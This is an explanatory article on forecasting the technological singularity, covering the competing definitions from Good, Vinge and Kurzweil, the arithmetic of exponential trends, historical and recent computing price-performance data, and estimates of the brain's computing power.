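# Forecasting the technological singularity from computing trends, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

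## What a singularity forecast claims and how a date is calculated

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technical change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for people to follow or foresee. A singularity forecast gives a date for it. Most forecasters take a quantity that engineers have measured for decades, usually how much computing a fixed sum of money buys, and extend its steady growth to the level at which machines should match or outdo the human mind. The two best-known forecasts are those of Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, who in 1993 predicted the singularity between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects it in 2045. The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam reported in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958) that von Neumann once spoke of accelerating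 progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history.

### Three meanings of the word

A date means little without a description of the event, and forecasters have used the one word for at least three.

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human ability would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it "more probable than not"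 that someone would build one in the twentieth century, most likely out of vast artificial neural circuitry, and he believed that human survival depended on building it early. His argument concerns what follows once the first machine exists and contains no trend line.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's runaway and argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, our models of the future stop working and we have to discard them. The science-fiction writers who extrapolated most carefully had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arrive. Computers could reach it by themselves, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become so closely linked to machines that they counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain directly. The first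 three depend largely on better hardware, and the remarkably steady improvement in hardware was his main ground for giving a date. Enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, stood by that range, which ends four years from now.

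*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes the singularity as a merger of people with their machines. Kurzweil expects billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries to add machine intelligence to biological intelligence. The biological part stays the same size while the machine part at least doubles every year, so the machine part soon makes up nearly all of the total and the difference between human and machine disappears. He bases the date, 2045, on an estimate of the brain's computing power and on the falling price of computing. He disagrees with Vinge's view that the singularity is a wall we cannot see past. He writes that the change will look like a rupture to people who remain "unenhanced", but that those who merge will grow smarter along with it, and that we can already reason about what lies on the other side.

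The three ideas conflict when taken strictly, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) showed. If technical change follows smooth curves, a forecaster can say when a machine of a given power will arrive. If nobody can foresee what a mind smarter than their own will do, the forecast has to stop there. And if smarter machines improve themselves at the speed of transistors, progress leaves the old curve. At best, then, a curve that human engineers produced can date the arrival of smarter machines, but it cannot reliably predict what happens in 2099. Kurzweil extends it that far anyway, writing that by the end of the century the machine part of our intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as unaided human intelligence. However he reached that figure, it is about what eighty doublings give (2^80 is roughly 1.2 × 10^24), or one doubling a year from 2020 to 2100. That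 is the ordinary pace of the computer industry, even though the arrival of smarter machines should have changed it.

The word is also easily confused with the mathematical term, which can mean a point at which a quantity exceeds every finite limit. Kurzweil's example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks to zero. In a finite-time singularity, the quantity goes to infinity on a definite date, as 1/(2045 − t) would in 2045. None of the three forecasters relies on a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil expects growth rates that look vertical but remain finite. Vinge, in his lecture notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), explained the term as a place where some regularity breaks down, and added that nothing there has to become infinite. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), took Good's chain of machines designing better machines as the core sense, with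 or without a divergence to infinity.

### Exponential growth and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is the stretch in which that factor is two. If the quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of d years, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

Doubling every year means growth of 100% a year, doubling every 1.5 years means about 59%, and doubling every 2.5 years means about 32%.

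Kurzweil uses a story about a lake to explain why exponential growth surprises people. Lily pads on the lake double every few days, and the owner watches for months without seeing much change. He goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find that they have covered the whole lake and killed the fish. Seven doublings multiply a number by 128, enough to go from just under 1% to full coverage. His historical example is the internet of the mid-1980s, which had tens of thousands of nodes. The number was doubling every year, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so the sensible forecast for 1995 was tens of millions. A straight-line projection, based on the few thousand nodes engineers could add each year, would have predicted only some tens of thousands more.

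On ordinary graph paper an exponential hugs the bottom of the chart and then shoots up. On a logarithmic chart it is a straight line. The vertical axis of such a chart runs 1, 10, 100, 1,000, so that equal distances stand for equal multiplications, and a quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year climbs the same distance every year. In symbols, taking logarithms of the formula above gives

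log₁₀ N(t) = log₁₀ N₀ + (0.301/d) × t,

which is the equation of a line with slope 0.301/d. Anyone can read the doubling time off the chart with a ruler: if the line takes five years to rise by a factor of ten, the doubling time is 5 × 0.301, or about 1.5 years.

The straight line also shows that an exponential has no "knee", though the term recurs in this literature. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was starting to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. But where an exponential appears to bend depends on the range of the chart. On a chart of 2^t from year 0 to year 10, the bend appears around year 7. On a chart that runs to year 20, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, it appears around year 17.

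One of Kurzweil's most reproduced charts plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with the time until the next milestone on one axis and the time before the present on the other. Because both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means that the gaps between milestones shrink in step with the distance to the present, not that there is a constant doubling time. The milestones therefore crowd together towards whatever year the chart counts back from.

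### From a trend to a date

To get a date, the forecaster needs a trend with a known doubling time and a threshold, the level the trend must reach for the forecast event to happen. Setting N(t) in the first formula equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

years = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level).

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings still to come. Suppose the threshold lies a thousand times above the present level. Ten doublings make 1,024, so log₂(1,000) is 9.97, and the wait is about 10 years if the doubling time is one year, 15 years if it is 1.5, and 25 years if it is 2.5. Wider gaps work the same way:

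| Threshold / present level | Doubling time 1 year | Doubling time 1.5 years | Doubling time 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
| 10,000,000,000 | 33 years | 50 years | 83 years |

If a forecaster sets the threshold ten times too low, the calculation leaves out 3.3 doublings. At a doubling time of 1.5 years, that makes the forecast date five years too early, however far away the date is. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect as the gap grows. A forecaster who assumes 1.5 years when the true figure is 2.5 will be ten years too early over a thousandfold gap and more than thirty years too early over the largest gap in the table.

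Vinge's paper describes a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants disagreed about the raw power of the brain. One minority thought the largest computers of that year were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. With a doubling time of 1.5 years, the formula gives hardware parity in about 2007 for the first estimate and about 2042 for the second, so the threshold alone can move the date by 35 years even when the trend is the same. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years.

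The calculation rests on two assumptions that do not appear in the equation. The first is that the doubling time stays constant until the threshold is reached. Vinge wrote that if the brain turned out to be as powerful as the second group suspected, engineers might find in the early 2000s that they could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Hardware progress would then level off, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. The second assumption is that crossing the threshold brings about the event, but a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software. Vinge expected many false starts in writing it, and thought that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had passed the brain by a substantial margin. Kurzweil also expected a delay, with adequate software arriving some fifteen years after the first supercomputers with enough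 computing power.

Kurzweil also uses a looser method that needs no threshold. He asks how long a goal would take at today's rate of progress, then shortens the answer because he estimates that the rate doubles every decade. When a Nobel laureate said in a debate that self-replicating molecular machines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil agreed about the amount of work but replied that it would take 25 calendar years. He gets 25 if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, so that the first decade yields 20 years' worth of progress at today's rate, the second 40, and half of the third another 40. With smooth doubling, the answer is about 30. A more serious weakness is that progress in general, unlike computing speed, has no unit. Kurzweil infers its rate from the shrinking gaps in lists of historical milestones.

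Muehlhauser and Salamon's (2012) argument for an intelligence explosion does not assume that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, will hold or that technology grows exponentially. Their forecast is therefore less precise, and they say only that human-level AI may come this century.

### What later forecasts add

Later forecasts add growth that speeds itself up. Kurzweil already described a mild version, which he calls a second level of exponential growth. As computers became more useful, people spent more on improving them, and the industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to over a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005. AI offers a more direct loop, because it can work on its own successors. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* identifies three places where this could happen: software, chip technology and chip production. Software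 has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model, and chip production has the longest, because someone has to build the factories. In the date formula, such a loop shortens the doubling time as the forecast runs. If the first doubling takes 1.5 years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a thousandfold gap closes in under 10 years instead of 15. If the shortening never ended, infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 years, and the curve would have a finite-time singularity.

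The other addition is a set of enabling technologies. Faster computers cannot repair a body or build a house by themselves, so Kurzweil relies on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he calls GNR, to let machine intelligence act in the physical world. Each has its own trend and threshold. For example, nanotechnology must produce robots small enough to travel through capillaries before the merger he describes can begin.

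The formula contains no human, social or institutional factors, and critics argue that the forecasts leave them out. A human factor is a limit or choice of individual people, such as the speed at which a scientist can think. Kurzweil concedes that unaided people will be unable to keep up, but answers that machines will take over the work. A social factor is a custom or attitude that many people share, such as a taboo against building thinking machines. Vinge dismissed this possibility, arguing that automation gives such an advantage in trade and war that if one society forbade it, others would get it first. An institutional factor is a rule or procedure of an organisation, such as drug approval. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil predicted five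 to ten years, because researchers had already produced the effect in mice by blocking a gene. Even on his schedule, human tests under the US Food and Drug Administration were still several years away, and faster computers do not shorten a test that follows patients for a year.

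## The trend in computing power per dollar

Forecasters often use "Moore's law" to mean any steady improvement in computing, which mixes up at least four quantities. Moore's law proper concerns the number of transistors, or tiny electronic switches, on one chip. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create one AI model, and it rises whenever developers spend more, even if chips do not improve. The price of a given AI ability is what a user pays for a model to answer, say, three-quarters of the questions in a science exam correctly. It falls when chips get cheaper or when programmers find ways to do the same work with fewer operations. The doubling times range from about three months to more than two years, so a forecaster who puts the wrong quantity into the date formula can be wrong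 by decades.

### From transistors to operations per dollar

Gordon Moore, later the chairman of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In the mid-1970s he revised the doubling time to two years. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi describes how later writers stretched Moore's observation, which concerned the cost of making chips, to cover processor speed, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond what Moore had assumed.

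Kurzweil combines trends in transistor price and speed to argue that computing power per dollar doubles about every year, faster than the two-year doubling of transistor counts in Moore's law. By his 2005 figures, the average price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years. Transistors also became about a thousand times faster over thirty years, or one doubling every three years, because electrons had less distance to travel. A buyer gets both benefits, so the rates add up to 1/1.6 + 1/3, or about 0.96 doublings a year, which is one doubling in slightly more than a year. Kurzweil's own figure is 1.1 years.

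### Kurzweil's chart and the chain of S-curves

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of 49 famous computing machines from across the twentieth century. For each one he plots instructions per second per thousand dollars, corrected for inflation, on a logarithmic axis. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that a magnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar rose through all five, so Moore's law describes only the latest part of a longer trend. The line also bends upwards, and Kurzweil estimates that the doubling time fell from three years at the start of the century to two years in the middle and about one year by 2005.

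Kurzweil explains the shape of the trend with S-curves. A technology improves slowly at first, then fast, and then levels off as it nears its physical ceiling. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios, and around 1960 they began to replace tubes in computers. Research money shifts towards a successor because the ceiling is near, and each new S-curve climbs faster and higher than the one before, so a chain of them looks like one long exponential. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns attributes the acceleration to engineers using the products of one generation to build the next, as chip designers do when they work on computers. In 2005 he expected the integrated circuit to level off before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to take over as the sixth technology.

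Kurzweil also compares two computers he used himself. The IBM 7094 he used as a student at MIT in 1967 cost millions of dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. His personal computer in 2004 cost $2,000 and ran two billion. It was 8,000 times faster and about 1,000 times cheaper, an eight-million-fold gain in computing power per dollar. Kurzweil counts this as 24 doublings in 37 years, or one every 18.5 months, but eight million is closer to 23 doublings, or one about every 19 months. Either figure lies between the doubling times he gives for mid-century (two years) and 2005 (one year). He adds that accounting for the newer computer's larger memory, better instructions and faster communications would shorten the doubling time further, but he does not estimate by how much.

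### Two centuries of computing costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compiled a larger record of 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He measured their speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. He estimated what each device cost to buy and run, and linked the addition speeds of early machines to the scores of later ones on standard test programs. Linking different tests over such a long period could introduce drift, so he checked his index by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion in his index.

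Between 1850 and 2006 the price of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Nordhaus's statistical fit gives these rates for each period, to which the last column adds the time in which the price halved:

| Period | Yearly fall in price (logarithmic rate) | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
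| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

(A logarithmic rate of 69% a year means that the price halves every year.)

The two records broadly agree on the period after the war. Prices fell quickly long before Moore made his observation, which supports Kurzweil's view that the trend extends beyond the microchip. The records disagree about the decades before the war. A doubling every three years from 1900 to 1940 would have made computing about 10,000 times cheaper. Nordhaus found almost no trend before 1945, and *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, put the gain over the whole preceding century at perhaps tenfold. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Tokyo, adding fifty numbers in 75 seconds on average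 against 120. The early data are poor, and estimates for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three, but that is far too little to explain the disagreement.

After 1945, the doubling time of computing power per dollar lengthened for three decades, dropped sharply in the mid-1980s and then rose a little, rather than shrinking smoothly. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Progress was faster after 1980 than before, but a forecaster in 1965 or 1980 who extrapolated the change in the growth rate would have predicted a slowdown.

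The choice of measure matters about as much as the choice of period. Nordhaus compared his own price index for computing with official US price indexes for computers. Between 1969 and 2004, the official indexes fell by 23% a year relative to general prices, while his fell by 50 to 58%. His index measures only how fast a machine computes, whereas economists usually price a bundle of features. A thousandfold improvement takes about 30 years at the official rate and 12 to 14 years at his. Speed is the more relevant measure for a forecast that compares machines with brains, but its trend doesn't show how quickly computers become more useful.

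### What has happened since 2005

Until about 2004, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. Then the voltage could drop no further, and clock speeds stalled at a few billion cycles per second. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their textbook *Computer Architecture*, put growth in single-processor speed at about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and only 3.5% a year after 2015. Manufacturers responded by putting many processors side by side. Graphics chips, and the AI chips that followed them, do thousands of simple operations at once. They suit neural networks well because most of the work is independent multiplications. Programs whose steps have to run in sequence gain much less.

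Kurzweil's newer figures, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), include this shift. He writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the 2005 book came out, and concludes that the world has "kept on schedule". That is 13.5 doublings, each taking about 16 months if the count runs to 2023, the last year on his new chart. One doubling a year would have given a factor of 262,000, about 23 times more. Price-performance has kept growing rapidly, but the doubling time has not fallen below the one year that he estimated in 2005. He now describes the line on the logarithmic chart as roughly straight, whereas in 2005 he stressed that it curved upwards.

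AI chips by themselves have improved more slowly than his record-holders. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the operations per second a dollar buys on such chips grow by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. The difference probably comes from the switch from general-purpose processors to AI chips, which gives a large one-time gain in operations per dollar. Once everyone has switched, only the slower improvement within AI chips is left.

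Counting operations has also become a less dependable way to measure computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI computing, counted in simple 8-bit operations, grew 2.6 times in a year. Its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate, grew 4.6 times. Both figures include the purchase of more chips as well as better ones.

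Training compute has grown faster than any hardware trend. Estimates of its growth for the largest models since about 2010 range from fourfold to sixfold a year, or a doubling every five to six months. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls this scaling the key to AI progress, ahead of better algorithms and data. But if price-performance improves only 1.3 times a year, a fivefold rise in training compute requires almost four times as much spending on chips and running time. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Four more years of that growth would raise its annual spending from $40 billion to about $10 trillion. A forecast that extrapolates training compute is therefore mostly a forecast about investment, and it cannot extend as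 far into the future as one that extrapolates price-performance.

### The falling price of a given AI ability

The most recent trend is the steepest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

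By one estimate, which compares yearly rates on a logarithmic scale, the price of an AI answer halves six times while the price of a computation halves once. However, Tom's Hardware notes in *The price of AI is crashing* that the computing series stops in 2001 and that the AI prices from before 2023 are extrapolations.

The rate also slows over time. The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop reflects shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects other estimates, which range from about threefold a year on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold for the price of text at some levels of ability.

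*The Price of Progress* also found that the cost of using the best models is rising by 3 to 18 times a year. Newer models are larger and work through more steps before they answer. This cost can rise while the price of a fixed ability falls, because the best models gain new abilities each year. Forecasters can use the falling price to estimate how soon an existing ability will become cheap enough to use everywhere. The evidence on this point is good. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Forecasters cannot use the falling price to estimate when a machine will first have an ability that no machine has today.

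### What keeps the line straight

One explanation for the steady fall in the price of computing, which no law of nature requires, is that forecasting it helps to bring it about. Chip companies, their suppliers and their customers all plan years ahead, and each loses money if it falls out of step with the others. The industry therefore published a common roadmap of the feature sizes it expected to reach, and companies set their research budgets by it. Mollick (2006) describes how engineers turn predictions from Moore's law into production goals, and how meeting those goals then confirms the law. He also thinks that the law's reputation is better than its record.

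Chip sales have funded the roadmap. Kurzweil reports that the price of a bit of memory halved every 1.5 years while the number of bits sold doubled every 1.1 years. Together, these rates imply revenue growth of 18% a year, which matches the figure he records for the semiconductor industry between 1958 and 2002. Revenue grew because customers responded to lower prices by buying disproportionately more, and that revenue paid for further improvements.

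Much of that money paid for researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares the growth in transistors per chip with the research effort behind it. Growth held at about 35% a year, a doubling roughly every two years, because the industry kept increasing its research effort. That effort, measured as spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, rose 18-fold after 1971, so doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

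In his 2024 book, Kurzweil attributes the falling price of computing to the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance makes the next one easier to design. Bloom and his co-authors measured the net effect, including the help chip designers got from better computers, and found that the next step had still become much harder. Kurzweil could answer that growth in research effort is part of his theory, since he counts rising investment as one of the things that accelerate progress. But the trend would then depend on research effort, which the chart does not plot. If the number of researchers, human or artificial, stopped growing, Bloom's figures imply that the line would start to flatten.

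There is still a good case for using these trends over short periods. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts computing trends among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware and because investors with their own money at stake make informed bets. The report also lists a limitation of current methods, which is that forecasts tend to shape what they predict. This tendency helps a chip roadmap stay accurate while funding lasts, but it also makes a long run of accurate predictions weaker evidence than it looks.

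### Whether the points were chosen to fit

Kurzweil's trend through 49 machines depends on which machines he selected. He chose famous ones, and his 2024 chart plots only the best price-performance achieved up to that time. A chart of record-holders can never go down, and it hides the spread among ordinary machines. It is a reasonable way to estimate when a threshold first becomes reachable, but a poor guide to what most people can buy.

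Kurzweil argues that other selections of machines give the same picture. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a similar upward-bending chart from a different but overlapping set of computers. Nordhaus's set of 253 devices is a better test. It confirms rapid exponential growth from the mid-1940s but does not support the early part of Kurzweil's chart. That leaves about eighty years of growth, with a doubling time that has varied between one and three years. The evidence for a century-long acceleration depends heavily on which early machines are included.

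The chain of S-curves is harder to test, because a historian can always divide a long rise into stages afterwards and name each one after the technology of the time. The theory can be tested only by its prediction of the next technology. Kurzweil predicted that molecular computing would replace the integrated circuit by 2020, but it had not done so by then and has not since. Manufacturers stack memory chips in layers, which uses the third dimension, but they still make them from silicon. In 2024 Kurzweil still expected new technologies to succeed the transistor once it reached its physical limits. Price-performance kept growing in the meantime, so his extrapolation did better than his explanation for the growth.

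Kurzweil has a fair answer to the claim that Moore's law is only a planning target that the chip industry works to meet. He points out that the same kind of growth appears in fields without such a roadmap. The price-performance of magnetic disks also rose exponentially, though disks store data by a different physical method and were developed by different engineers at different companies. The cost of reading one letter of DNA fell from about ten dollars in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004, halving every year and a half.

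Kurzweil may have picked the fields that grew fastest. Roodman and Bye compared AI with slower technologies as well, and their ratios imply that the price of lithium batteries halved about every five years and the price of electricity about every fifteen in the century up to 1973. Those prices also fell exponentially, but a thousandfold gain at the battery rate takes about fifty years. Kurzweil applies his law to all technology but claims a doubling time of about a year only for information technologies, so the slower pace of batteries and electricity does not contradict him. However, he also expects physical products to become a kind of information technology once nanotechnology can manufacture them, and a forecast that applies the doubling time of computer chips to medicine or factories depends on that being true.

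## Estimating how much computing power matches a human brain

To predict when machines will reach human level, forecasters have usually used the brain's estimated computing power as the threshold on the price-performance trend. They reason that a computer with that much power and the right software could do what a person does. Nobody can directly measure how much computing a brain does, and published estimates range from 10^14 operations per second (a hundred trillion) to more than 10^25.

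### Moravec's comparison with the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. This is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

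He then estimated that this much computing would cost $1,000 before 2030. The supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to do what any person can do. The date formula gives a similar result. By his figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, so matching the brain would take 26.6 doublings from then. At 18 months per doubling, that would happen in 2030. At the 12 months he observed in the late 1990s, it would have happened in 2017, so his estimate left a wide margin.

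The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the multiplication by size. He puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, but he multiplies by the ratio of their volumes, which is 100,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12 instructions per second, a hundred times less. Volume may be the better guide, because connections take up much of the brain's tissue, but using it delays the forecast date by 6.6 doublings of computing power.

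Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found that plausible but had no separate measurement of it. If Kasparov could apply only a thousandth, the estimate for the brain would be thirty times higher. The comparison also depends on the chess program. Kurzweil reports that by 2002, better software let Deep Fritz, running on eight personal computers, play as well as Deep Blue.

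The method assumes that machine ability grows with computing power, and Moravec supported this with historical evidence. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers spent those decades on machines of about 1 MIPS, because their budgets shrank and each new generation of computers went to more research groups. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to read printed text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. This is good evidence that AI needs fast hardware, but it doesn't show that fast hardware is enough.

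### Kurzweil's dates: 2020, 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil compared Moravec's estimate with two others. Lloyd Watts, who builds software models of hearing, needed about 10^11 operations per second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The brain regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. Researchers at the University of Texas simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement, using 10^8 operations per second. That is 10,000 per neuron, or 10^15 for the brain's 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil treated the agreement between the estimates as confirmation and adopted 10^16 to be cautious.

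The three estimates agree less closely than they appear to. Moravec scaled his up by size, while the other two were scaled up by number of neurons. If he had used neurons, his figure would have been a hundredth of Watts's. All three are also based on brain regions that handle seeing, hearing or movement, not language or planning.

Kurzweil separately estimated the computing power needed to copy a particular person's mind, which he thought might require simulating every connection between neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. Each can carry a new signal every five milliseconds, for about 10^16 signals a second. At 1,000 calculations per signal, the total is 10^19 calculations a second.

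His chart projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second by 2025. Personal computers in 2005 performed just over 10^9, so this required 23 doublings in 20 years, or one every ten months. He moved the date up to about 2020 by adding special-purpose chips, which could be a thousand times better at repetitive calculations, and idle computers on the internet, which could add another factor of 100 to 1,000. Including the idle computers is generous, since the $1,000 does not buy them.

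Kurzweil based his date for human-level AI on when the software would be ready, which he expected to be about a decade after the hardware. He thought engineers would learn how the brain works by scanning it, eventually with microscopic robots in its blood vessels, and would have detailed models of every region by the late 2020s. He predicted that computers would then pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing in text, by the end of the 2020s, and he usually gives the year as 2029.

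For the singularity itself he compared the computing power that the world builds in one year with the power of all human brains:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| World spending on computing in a year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Operations per second built in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| All human brains (10^10 people × 10^16) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
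| New machines compared with all brains | equal | a billion times more |

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 because a billionfold gain seemed to him a profound change. He did not place it in the early 2030s, because machines would then only equal humanity.

The multiplication is correct, but the top row requires 30 doublings to go from 10^17 to 10^26, or one every five months from 2032 to 2045. In the same chapter, Kurzweil also says that special chips and idle computers could raise the early-2030s figure to 10^20, but reaching 10^26 by 2045 would still take a doubling every eight months. Starting from 10^17 in 2032, with one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy 10^26 operations per second in about 2062. With a doubling every 16 months, the rate his own later figures imply for the years since 2005, it would do so in about 2072. The 2045 date therefore depends on the doubling time shrinking,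 which he predicted but which has not happened so far.

The calculation also treats operations per second as a measure of intelligence. A billion times as many operations means a billion times as much intelligence only if software can turn all of them into useful thought and nothing else limits the machines.

### Why estimates differ by many powers of ten

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimates the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Simulating only the pulses neurons send each other takes about 10^18 operations per second. Adding the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches raises this to 10^22, and adding the chemistry inside the cells raises it to 10^25. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates the computing power needed to perform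 tasks as well as a brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10^21 is needed.

The last two columns of this table show how many doublings each figure adds to Moravec's threshold and how long they take at 1.5 years each:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Extra doublings | Extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
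| Moravec, matching function | 10^14 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Kurzweil, matching function | 10^16 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, pulses between neurons | 10^18 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Kurzweil, copying one person | 10^19 | 16.6 | 25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | 26.6 | 40 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | 36.5 | 55 |

Estimates vary mostly because some are for doing a brain's work and others are for simulating its parts. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computing than the calculator itself performs, and adding two numbers doesn't require it. Kurzweil makes the same point with the pancreas, whose cells are each very complicated. Experimental implants regulate insulin by measuring blood sugar and releasing the right dose, without imitating any of those cells.

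The neuroscientist Anthony Bell, whom Kurzweil quotes at length, doubted that the brain's work can be separated so neatly from its parts. Engineers design a computer so that its physics does not interfere with its logic. Bell argued that in a brain, molecules inside each neuron change how it responds to signals, how it fires and which new connections it forms, so the neuron is not a self-contained unit of computing. If he is right, the useful figure is further down the table. Kurzweil replies that working models of brain regions have needed less computing than the detail of their cells would suggest.

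Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much computing the brain itself can do. Erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith based one of his methods on this limit. The figure of 10^25 for cell chemistry is higher because simulating the brain takes far more arithmetic than the brain itself does.

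Forecasters often defend a rough threshold by noting that a tenfold error shifts the forecast by only 3.3 doublings. Kurzweil wrote that a thousandfold error would delay the singularity by only about eight years, a millionfold error by 15 and a billionfold error by 21. Those figures again assume a shrinking doubling time. At a steady 16 months, the delays are 13, 27 and 40 years. Small errors therefore matter little, but the estimates in the table differ by up to eleven powers of ten.

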